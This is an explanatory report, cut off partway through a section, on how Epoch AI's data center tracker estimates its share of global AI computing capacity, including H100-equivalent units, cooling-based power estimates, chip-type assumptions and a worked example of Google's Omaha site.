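# How much of the world's AI computing power data center trackers cover, and how uncertain chip counts affect the estimate

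## What the coverage share measures

A data center tracker is a database that lists individual AI data centers and estimates the power and computing capacity of each. Its coverage share is the fraction of the world's running AI computing capacity that is at the listed sites. Anyone who uses a tracker to judge how fast or where AI companies are building needs to know this share, because a trend among the listed sites may not hold for the rest.

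The main example is the tracker run by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the tracker covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, meaning the institute sees a 90% chance that the true share is in that range. The tracker could therefore be missing most of the world's capacity or only about a fifth of it.

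### Chips, data centers and trackers

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia sells the most AI chips and calls them GPUs (graphics processing units). AMD in the United States and Huawei in China also sell them. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom accelerators, which are AI chips that a cloud company designs mainly for its own data centers.

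Companies install the chips by the thousand and pack them tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one common Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI hardware commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove the AI rack's heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it away from the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air. Outsiders can find AI data centers in large part because satellites can photograph this outdoor equipment.

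In its tracker, Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run AI hardware, are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator. A single hall and a campus of eight halls each count as one entry.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the tracker with 13 large sites, all in the United States. The tracker now lists nearly 100, some of them abroad. Epoch's staff find leads in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images and local permit files. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for a Meta data center.

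### Why nobody has a full list

The United States has more large AI data centers than any other country, and its government is only starting to count them. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot surveys. It identified 196 companies to survey that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). In April the agency announced plans for a mandatory survey for the first time, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

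The EIA formally proposed its data center energy survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that every US data center with at least 1 megawatt of design capacity for computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 respondents, would fill out an annual form starting in 2027. The EIA said it proposed the survey because no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers. It did not say in the notice whether answering would be compulsory.

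Even if every operator answered the EIA's survey, the public would not get the missing list, because the EIA plans to publish only aggregate figures. The EIA has said the survey will cover energy use and the buildings' physical and operational characteristics, but has not mentioned which chips they hold. The survey is also limited to the United States.

Industry directories come closer, at least on the number of sites. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) uses one such directory, Data Center Map, to count more than 3,000 operating data centers in the United States and more than 1,500 in development. But a directory like this includes data centers of every kind, even those that host websites and company email, and a count of buildings doesn't show how many AI chips are inside them.

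To get that figure, a tracker has to work site by site, which is difficult for several reasons. Some data centers don't appear in any news report or existing database. Depending on the county, published permit files may contain anything from blueprints to nothing. A standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, yet Epoch AI notes that it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. When an AI company rents capacity from a cloud company, the two often keep secret which site the deal covers and how much of it.

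### The fraction and its two halves

Nobody can list all the sites, but there is a way to estimate the total without them. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. An estimate of what those companies have shipped is therefore also an estimate of what must be installed somewhere, whether or not anyone knows the address. The coverage share takes its denominator from that estimate:

C = T / D

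T is the tracked operational capacity, the estimated computing capacity already running at the sites in the tracker, excluding planned capacity. The shipped stock is the cumulative capacity of AI chips sold or delivered worldwide up to a given date, and D is the part of that stock that has been deployed. T and D must refer to the same date and use the same unit.

The word "deployed" matters because chips do not start running as soon as they are delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the institute's denominator, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, even if they are not yet online. Some of them are in storage or in unfinished data halls. Dividing T by the whole shipped stock would count these idle chips as capacity that the tracker had missed.

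The denominator splits by manufacturer:

D = D(Nvidia) + D(non-Nvidia)

The second term is the portion of the non-Nvidia stock that is already running. The non-Nvidia stock consists of shipped chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and other designers. This term is the smaller of the two, since Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, but it is harder to estimate. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to estimate the number of chips. Google and Amazon mostly install their own chips in their own data centers, so they have no comparable sales to report, and outsiders have to estimate their chip counts from suppliers' earnings, scattered company remarks and the size of the buildings.

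T and D do not have quite the same scope, either. Epoch AI mostly restricts its tracker to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, while its count of Nvidia chips goes back to 2022. Almost all chips in older halls therefore count in D but not in T, so the coverage share would be below 100% even if the tracker included every site within its scope. It is hard to tell how far below. Shipments have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of the stock, but some of those chips may have gone into older halls.

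### One unit for every chip

A plain count of chips would not do for either half of the fraction, because AI chips differ a great deal in speed. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = (peak 8-bit operations per second) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

For a whole site, the numerator is the number of chips times the peak speed of each. "8-bit" means that each of the numbers the chips process takes up eight binary digits. This format is coarse by the standards of scientific computing but good enough for much AI work. The institute chose it because the major AI companies now widely use it to train and run models.

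The divisor is based on the H100's speed. Nvidia specifies 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the chip reaches that rate only when it can skip half of the numbers in a table because they are zeros. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most training of leading models does not use that shortcut.

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal roughly 670,000 H100e. Counting only chips would make the two fleets look equal, although the TPUv7 fleet is more than three times as fast.

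The H100e is calculated from chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Using another unit could also give a different coverage share for the same sites, because the tracked sites may not have the same mix of chips as the rest of the world.

### Sites, plans and single-site errors

To illustrate C, suppose that 100 AI data centers are running worldwide, with chips totaling 10 million H100e. A tracker lists 20 of these sites, which together run 4 million H100e. Builders plan to add another 12 million H100e worldwide in the next few years, including 9 million at the 20 listed sites.

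| | At tracked sites | In the world | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running capacity | 4 million H100e | 10 million H100e | 40% |
| Number of sites | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Planned additions | 9 million H100e | 12 million H100e | 75% |

The coverage share is the 40% figure. It is twice the share of sites because the sites the tracker has found are larger, averaging 200,000 H100e compared with 75,000 for the 80 others. If the tracker's staff found ten more sites of 10,000 H100e each, the share of sites would rise from 20% to 30%, but the coverage share would rise only from 40% to 41%.

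Epoch AI's list is also tilted toward large sites, because the institute mostly gives priority to data centers with the most computing capacity, though it sets a lower bar outside the United States for the sake of global balance. The largest site on the list, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e, as much as 110 of the small sites in the example. The tracker's coverage can't be worked out by dividing its hundred or so entries by the 3,000 data centers in the industry directory, which would give 3%. Many of the 3,000 are not AI data centers, some of the tracker's entries are outside the United States, and a count of sites gives Colossus 2 the same weight as a single small hall. Epoch AI also warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

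Counting planned capacity is an easier mistake to make, because announcements often include plans. In the example, someone who added the planned 9 million H100e to the 4 million already running, and divided by D, would get a coverage share of 130%. Real plans are just as large relative to running capacity. When the tracker opened in November 2025, its 13 sites had about 2.5 million H100e in operation. Epoch AI expected a single site, Microsoft's Fairwater, to start its first phase in March 2026 and reach its full 5 million only in September 2027. Companies often leave such stages out of their announcements, so a reader can easily mistake the final figure for current capacity.

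Nobody could calculate the table's 75% for the real world. The denominator for running capacity comes from chip shipments, but there are no shipments to add up for chips that nobody has made yet. Plans also change. For example, the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. This keeps out much speculative capacity, but it also means that the tracker does not try to list every plan.

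A tracker can measure individual sites accurately and still have poor coverage. If the tracker in the example measured all 20 of its sites perfectly, C would still be 40%, because the other 80 sites would still be missing. Conversely, a large error at one site can have little effect on the coverage share. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power (the electrical capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads) fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size in computing capacity would turn a site of 200,000 H100e into one of 280,000, which matters a lot to anyone studying that site. But it would move the coverage share by less than one percentage point, and an opposite error at another site could cancel it.

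Errors in the same direction at every site do not cancel out. If the tracker's method overstated the computing power of each of the 20 sites by 10%, T would be 4.4 million H100e and the coverage share would be 44%, even though the tracker had found nothing new.

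## Published estimates from 2025 to 2026

The 46% figure is the latest and highest of five coverage estimates published since early 2025. The first was for an older database of AI supercomputers, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the other four were for Epoch AI's data center tracker.

| Date | Database | Entries | Running capacity (T) | World stock (D) | Coverage share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
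| March 2025 | AI supercomputers | over 500 systems | – | – | 10–20% |
| November 4, 2025 | Data centers | 13 sites | 2.5 million H100e | roughly 15 million H100e | about 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | Data centers | 56 sites | 5.2 million H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | Data centers | 86 sites | – | – | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | Data centers | 99 sites | – | – | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

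The dashes mark numbers that the main descriptions of these estimates leave out. The abstract of the supercomputer paper gives only the resulting range. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarizes the September announcement in one sentence that gives the percentage and the number of sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the December percentage and its interval, and refers readers to a separate notebook for the calculation.

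The November result doesn't quite match its inputs, since 2.5 divided by 15 is nearly 17%. Rounding could explain the difference, because 2.4 million out of 15.5 million would be about 15%.

The site counts include data centers that are still under construction. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, showed 76 sites operating and 20 under construction on November 18. The March row counts the 56 sites in the data that Epoch AI published with that estimate in June 2026. Only 31 of them had any capacity running on March 31.

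### The older database

The March 2025 figure comes from the supercomputer dataset, which Epoch AI now calls the GPU Clusters database, and is not part of the tracker's series. The dataset covers systems from 2019 to 2025 that, when they first ran, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. It relies mainly on company disclosures and media reports, whereas the tracker's staff use satellite images and permits to check a site's capacity independently, as Epoch AI explained when the tracker opened.

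The tracker also has a much higher minimum size. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a US site generally has to reach about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. This higher minimum is why 13 sites could cover about as much of the world's capacity in November 2025 as 500 systems had in March. The two shares can't be added together because some facilities, such as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are in both databases.

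### From 15% to 26%

The tracker's share rises only if T grows faster than D. T can rise when staff find sites that were already running, when builders switch on more chips at sites already listed, or when Epoch AI revises an old estimate upward. D also keeps growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022. At that rate, a tracker's share would fall from 44% to 33% in three months if T did not change.

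The June 2026 data includes a history of each site's capacity, which makes it possible to separate some of these causes. The 56 sites add up to about 4.9 million H100e for March 31, slightly below the published 5.2 million. (The sum leaves out a test entry that repeats the numbers for Google's Omaha site.) The same sum for November 4, 2025 is 3.1 million, compared with the 2.5 million that Epoch AI had published at the time for 13 sites. Newly found sites and revisions account for the net increase of 0.6 million.

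The newly found sites must have contributed more than that. At least two of the original 13, Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, had nothing running yet in November 2025, so at most 11 were running. The 11 largest sites in the June data had a combined 2.3 million H100e on that date. At least 0.8 million H100e was therefore at sites added after the launch, and Epoch AI must have lowered its estimates for some of the original ones.

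The denominator changed as well. In November, Epoch AI divided by all the chips delivered so far. In March it divided by the chips sold through the end of 2025, to allow three months for installation. Working back from 20.2 million at Emberson's growth rate, the chips sold three months before the November estimate would have come to about 12.4 million H100e. Here is the November figure recalculated in two steps:

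| Calculation | T | D | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, as published | 2.5 million | 15 million | 17% |
| With a three-month lag | 2.5 million | 12.4 million | 20% |
| With the lag and the June 2026 site data | 3.1 million | 12.4 million | 25% |
| March 2026, from the June 2026 site data | 4.9 million | 20.2 million | 24% |

Calculated the same way for both dates, the share hardly changed in those five months. This result depends somewhat on the assumed growth rate. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 per year. If the total stock had grown at that rate, the recalculated November share would be 23% instead of 25%. Either way, most of the published rise came from the longer list and the new denominator.

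Builders added about 1.8 million H100e at the 56 sites in this period. Half of that was at three sites already on the list in November: Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana (which Anthropic uses), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and Stargate Abilene. But the world's stock of AI computing power grew just as quickly.

New chip sales alone could account for the increase in D from roughly 15 million to 20.2 million, without any revision of past sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million on January 8, 2026, before most chip companies had reported their sales for the last quarter of 2025. One more quarter of growth at 3.3 times per year turns 15 million into 20.2 million.

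### From 26% to 44%

The share rose by 18 percentage points between the end of March and mid-September 2026. The June data's forecasts for each site suggest that construction accounts for only part of the rise. If every builder had kept to schedule, the 56 sites would have had almost 10 million H100e running by mid-September, about twice as much as in March.

Assuming growth of 2.5 to 3.3 times per year and the same three-month lag, the world stock would have reached 31 to 35 million H100e over the same period, and the 56 sites would have covered 28% to 32% of it. To reach 44%, Epoch AI needed another 4 to 6 million H100e, which must have come from upward revisions and the 30 or so sites added after June. This calculation is rough, and some of the forecasts were too high. In June, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e by the end of May, but the site was listed at only 536,000 until late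 November.

A press report from the summer doesn't fit well between these two estimates. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that, as of July, more than 60 sites operating or under construction had about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world stock of about 44 million H100e, but the growth rates above, with a three-month lag, give only 27 to 30 million for the end of July. The 12 million may include capacity that was not yet running, or the 27% may date from an earlier estimate.

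### From 44% to 46%

Although the share rose only slightly in the autumn, tracked capacity, T, increased substantially. The world stock grew by roughly 22% to 29% in the eleven weeks between the two estimates, so T had to grow by about 27% to 35% for the share to rise by two points.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatically generated changelog, sorts changes to sites into "buildout progress", which records new capacity that has started running, and "revisions". On November 30, Prometheus grew from 536,000 to 770,000 H100e. The next day, Google's Red Oak site grew from 108,000 to 279,000, its Fort Wayne site opened with 383,000, and OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates opened with 253,000. Together, the four sites added just over a million H100e in two days.

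Revisions can change a site's estimate even when nothing new has been switched on. On November 27, Epoch AI raised its figure for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100e, after raising its estimate of the site's IT power from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. The revision added about 370,000 H100e, more than the opening of the UAE site did.

Epoch AI can also revise its estimate of a site's computing capacity while leaving its power estimate almost unchanged. On November 6 it cut the capacity estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but the power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Capacity fell more because Epoch AI had previously assumed about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and now it assumed a mix of Huawei models and Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market.

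Some of the largest numbers in the changelog are for planned capacity and do not change T. For example, on December 2, Epoch AI raised the projected capacity of Google's Cedar Rapids site from 670,000 to almost 2.5 million H100e.

### The missing numbers for December

If cumulative sales grew 2.5 to 3.3 times per year from the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025, they would reach roughly 37 to 45 million H100e by early September 2026. If that total was the denominator of the December fraction, a 46% share means that the tracked sites were running about 17 to 21 million H100e.

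The tracker's power figures point to the lower end of that range. At the start of December, Epoch AI put the combined IT power of its 99 sites at 15.7 gigawatts. The five sites with the most computing capacity had 4.85 million H100e on 4.4 gigawatts, or about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other 94 sites had the same ratio, the total would be about 17 million H100e. But the ratio varies widely, from under 300 at Huawei's Wuhu site to more than 2,200 at Google's Fort Wayne site, so the match with the lower end of the range could be partly luck.

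In that case, the five largest sites would hold 23% to 28% of all tracked capacity. Most of the rest is at sites that were not on the original list. If Epoch AI had stopped looking for more sites, the tracker's share would still be close to its 2025 level.

### Commercial trackers

Several companies sell data about the industry, but it is unclear whether any of them publishes a comparable share. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, is the most obvious candidate and could have published one only to subscribers. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, discussed new research from Synergy Research, JLL and Uptime Institute on AI demand, data center construction and investment.

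Like the industry directories, a firm's totals can include data centers of every kind, so the firm would have to separate out the AI chips before calculating a coverage share.

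## Estimating the capacity running at tracked sites

Epoch AI estimates the capacity running at each listed site and adds up the results to get T, the numerator of the coverage share. Most operators don't publish how many chips a site has, so the staff usually use the cooling equipment visible outside to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. They then assume which chips those computers contain and divide the power by what each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

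### Finding sites and choosing which to list

A lead may identify only the county where a data center is located. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff looked through satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had already studied.

Data centers look much like warehouses and factories from above, so the staff look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. If they can't find the site in published images, they use AI tools to search for documents, such as a permit with a more precise address.

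The staff include only sites that meet Epoch AI's rules on opening dates, construction progress and size, but they make exceptions to the usual US minimum of about 100 megawatts. Globaia (2026), which republished the tracker's data in September, lists a 17-megawatt SpaceXAI cluster in Atlanta and a 28-megawatt CoreWeave site elsewhere in Georgia. Sites this small barely affect T. The Atlanta cluster has about 11,500 H100e, less than 1% of the capacity at Colossus 2.

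### From cooling equipment to IT power

Almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so the size of a site's cooling equipment is a guide to the size of its electrical load. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Staff identify the type of unit in high-resolution images, count the units and their fans, and calculate:

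IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because a site has to remove heat from its power supplies and lighting as well as its computers.

Permits and company statements often give the power of the whole facility instead, including the cooling equipment. To compare such figures with its own, Epoch AI uses a second formula:

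Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless it has better evidence for a site, the institute uses a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

The most useful permits are often air quality permits, which data centers normally need because their backup generators burn diesel. These permits list the number and size of the generators. Many operators install enough generators to run the whole site, but operators of the largest AI data centers increasingly install fewer, so the staff check the total generator capacity against other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, they had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

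If a company discloses the type and number of its chips, Epoch AI can calculate the power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it at fewer sites.

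A site in Melbourne, Australia, shows how the two methods can differ. The operator, Firmus, announced 18,400 Nvidia GB300 GPUs there, and the tracker's data, as republished by Globaia, gives the site 41 megawatts of IT power. That works out to about 1.95 kilowatts of server power per chip. The building has 53 large chillers, more than those GPUs need, but Epoch AI counts only the announced chips and doesn't speculate about what the extra chillers are for.

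### From IT power to H100e

For most sites the calculation runs the other way, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone, and the server overhead accounts for the rest of the server. For chips that Nvidia didn't make, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia rack. The site's capacity in H100e is the number of chips times the peak speed of each, divided by the speed of an H100.

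This calculation requires knowing the type of chip. Sometimes a company names it, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes that this was the case for the GB200 GPUs at that site. Otherwise Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the opening date. It uses its separate estimates of chip ownership to look up which chips the owner was acquiring at the time, and allows one quarter between sale and first use. For example, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 in a Google building that was running in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 in a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025.

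The published data labels each chip type and chip count as a company disclosure or an estimate, according to Epoch AI's guide to the fields, so readers can tell which sites have an inferred chip type.

### A worked example: Google's Omaha site

Google has a large data center in northwest Omaha, Nebraska. In its methodology, Epoch AI shows one of the buildings there, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts.

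That figure almost certainly covers two buildings. Epoch AI checks it against a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environmental agency, gives this flow as the total for 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. (The permit is for Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.) Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also puts each building's IT power at 79 megawatts. If the 210.5 megawatts were for one building, that building would have 2.7 times as much cooling as its computers need.

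The table converts the cooling capacity of the two buildings into H100e. Epoch AI doesn't say which chips the buildings contain, so the example assumes that Google filled both with TPUv7s.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling capacity | 14 towers × 15.04 MW | 210.5 MW | The cooling model is right for these towers |
| IT power | 210.5 MW / 1.33 | 158 MW | The cooling overhead is 1.33 |
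| Number of chips | 158 MW / (600 W × 1.74) | 151,300 | All chips are TPUv7s that use 600 watts each, Google's servers have the same overheads as Nvidia's, and all IT power is for AI |
| Total speed | 151,300 × 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.96 × 10²⁰ operations per second | Every chip counts at its peak 8-bit speed |
| Capacity in H100e | 6.96 × 10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | 352,000 H100e | None beyond those above |

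The overhead of 1.33 is just 210.5 megawatts of cooling divided by Epoch AI's 158 megawatts of IT power. By Epoch AI's own description, cooling capacity should be between IT power and facility power, which for Google is 1.2 times IT power, so 1.33 is higher than expected. Spare towers might explain the difference. If each of the two buildings keeps one of its seven towers in reserve, the other 12 can remove about 180 megawatts of heat, or 1.14 times the IT power.

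The TPUv7's speed and power figures come from Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series*, an unofficial compilation in which the 600 watts is approximate. Even so, the table's 352,000 H100e on 158 megawatts works out to about 2,230 H100e per megawatt, close to the roughly 2,210 that Epoch AI's numbers give for Google's newer Fort Wayne site, which opened in December 2026.

### The same building with other chips

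The two Omaha buildings began operating in 2024, so Google can't have opened them with TPUv7s, which it introduced in April 2025. They might have held TPUv6e chips instead, which perform 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at about 280 watts, according to Lynskey. In that case, the same 158 megawatts would run 324,000 chips, more than twice as many, but their combined capacity would be only 295,000 H100e.

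Epoch AI's actual estimate for the two buildings is much lower, at 88,000 H100e. Epoch AI presumably assumes the older TPUv5e and TPUv5p, given when the buildings opened. So even if the power estimate is exactly right, the capacity could differ by a factor of four depending on the chip.

Two Google sites in Nebraska, Omaha and Papillion, show the same effect. Each has an estimated 237 megawatts of IT power. Omaha has 199,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* lists only 101,000 at Papillion because it assumes older chips there.

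The range is even wider across companies and countries. The next table multiplies Omaha's 158 megawatts by the ratio of capacity to power at each of several sites. Besides Papillion's, the ratios come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Google Lincoln* and, for Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, from Globaia.

| Assumed chips | Site with this ratio | H100e per megawatt | Capacity on 158 megawatts |
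| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 189 | 30,000 H100e |
| TPUv4, v5e and v5p | Google Papillion | 426 | 67,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Huawei Horinger | 476 | 75,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 1,209 | 191,000 H100e |
| TPUv6e and v7 | Google Lincoln | 1,404 | 222,000 H100e |
| TPUv7 only | Worked example | 2,226 | 352,000 H100e |

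The Lincoln ratio suggests that 280 watts is too low for a TPUv6e, or at least lower than the figure Epoch AI uses. A mix of the two chips should fall between the results for each chip alone, 1,867 and 2,226 H100e per megawatt, but Lincoln's ratio is well below both. Small differences in rated power directly change the capacity estimate, and outsiders have only approximate figures for Google's chips.

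### Checks on the power estimates

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Omaha appears to be one of them. At the standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute to one ton of cooling (about 4.4 kilowatts), the water flow in Omaha's permit corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's figure. However, the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the towers, which the permit doesn't give and the conversion sets at a standard value.

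For other sites, the staff compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. The largest error was greater before the staff tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger than this range suggests. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The institute's overall judgment is that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which is a wider range than the first and narrower than the second.

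The backup generators at Omaha offer another rough check. NDEE lists 81 large generators for the two buildings, with a combined fuel use equal to about 590 megawatts of heat. At 40% efficiency, which is typical for large diesels, they can supply about 236 megawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of 158 megawatts for the computers implies a facility power of 190 megawatts, so the generators could run both buildings with about 46 megawatts to spare.

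Cleanview, another tracker of data center projects, lists the first Omaha building's capacity as 87 megawatts, 10% more than Epoch AI's figure of 79. Cleanview doesn't specify whether its figure includes cooling, and cooling could account for the whole difference.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook dry, air-cooled units for evaporative cooling towers. An evaporative tower removes much more heat per fan than a dry unit, so Epoch AI got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size. According to Lockwood, over 90% of the facility uses dry cooling.

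Epoch AI now puts the first Fairwater building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. It no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the site, and relies instead on company disclosures, regulatory filings and other evidence. With a peak PUE of 1.2, its estimate implies 443 megawatts for the facility, close to Lockwood's 450 megawatts. But the two estimates may come from the same company figure, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

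The staff caught this mistake because the result was absurd. If they had overestimated the power by only 50%, they might not have noticed.

These checks cover only power. Checking the chip type is harder, because a TPUv5p hall and a TPUv7 hall can look the same from above. In an analysis of the largest sites, Epoch AI put its 80% range for computing capacity at a factor of 1.3 for record-holding sites and 1.5 for the rest, which it has researched less and which often have less public information. Some errors have been much larger. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell from 130,000 H100e in the June 2026 data to 32,000 by September, a factor of about four.

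### When a building counts as running

T includes only operational capacity, which Epoch AI defines as the power that a facility can already draw, whether or not it is drawing all of it. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The coverage share needs no correction for this, since the denominator also counts every chip at its peak speed.

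Deciding when a building starts running is harder. Companies announce some opening dates, but Epoch AI's staff have to infer many others from images. They dated Building 1 at Omaha to April 8, 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment for five. At Building 3, they saw only minor construction work in May 2026 and estimated that it opened on June 30.

Small details in the images can suggest whether equipment or buildings are running. According to a site note republished by Globaia, some chillers at Zhangbei had snow in their fan openings in December 2025, which suggested that they were off, since warm air from a running chiller would have melted it. At Stargate Abilene in March 2026, two buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two already open. Epoch AI took this as a sign that these buildings might still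 be ramping up, and counted only the two open ones.

Even a company's own announcements can leave a building's start date unclear. Epoch AI counts the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin from April 16, 2026, the date in a post by Microsoft. But w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not announce until June that the site was "fully operational". The building has 446,000 H100e, equal to about 9% of the capacity the tracker counted as running at the end of March. If many of its chips started running only in June, T was noticeably too high during the spring.

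Epoch AI generally expects 80% of its opening dates to be within three months of the actual dates for record-holding sites and within six months for other sites.

### How the Omaha estimate changed

The staff also go back and revise sites that are already listed. Over the summer of 2026, they changed nearly every part of the Omaha estimate:

| | June 2026 data | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
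| Capacity of Buildings 1 and 2 | 65,000 H100e | 88,000 H100e |
| Building 3 opens | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Total with Building 3 | 140,000 H100e | 199,000 H100e |
| Building 4 opens | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Building 5 opens | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Total with Building 5 | 320,000 H100e | 904,000 H100e |

The change in the first row raised T immediately because Buildings 1 and 2 had been running since 2024. Their estimated capacity rose by about a third without any new construction.

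Epoch AI delayed the last two buildings by a year. It also nearly tripled the final total, because it assumes that Google will fill later buildings with more efficient chips. It gives each of the five buildings 79 megawatts of IT power, but puts the first at 40,000 H100e and the fifth at about 400,000.

Permits can show whether such plans are realistic. In a July 2026 public notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed allowing 24 more cooling towers at the site. If they are the same size as the first 14 and need the same overhead, they would support about 270 megawatts of IT power. This roughly matches the 237 megawatts Epoch AI expects for Buildings 3 to 5, assuming the new towers are for those buildings.

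### Do errors at different sites cancel?

How well errors at different sites offset each other depends on whether they are independent.

If they are, the relative error of the total is approximately:

Error of the total = e × √(x₁² + x₂² + …) / (x₁ + x₂ + …)

Here e is the relative error at a single site and x₁, x₂ and so on are the capacities of the sites. Errors cancel less when a few sites are much larger than the rest, because the small sites' errors can't offset theirs. For the 31 sites running on March 31, 2026, in the June data, the square root divided by the sum is 0.24. If the 80% range at each site is a factor of 1.5, or roughly 40%, the 80% range for the total is about 10%.

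But recent revisions suggest that the errors aren't independent. Besides the two older Omaha buildings, three Google sites went up between the June data and the autumn, although none of them appears to have gained a building:

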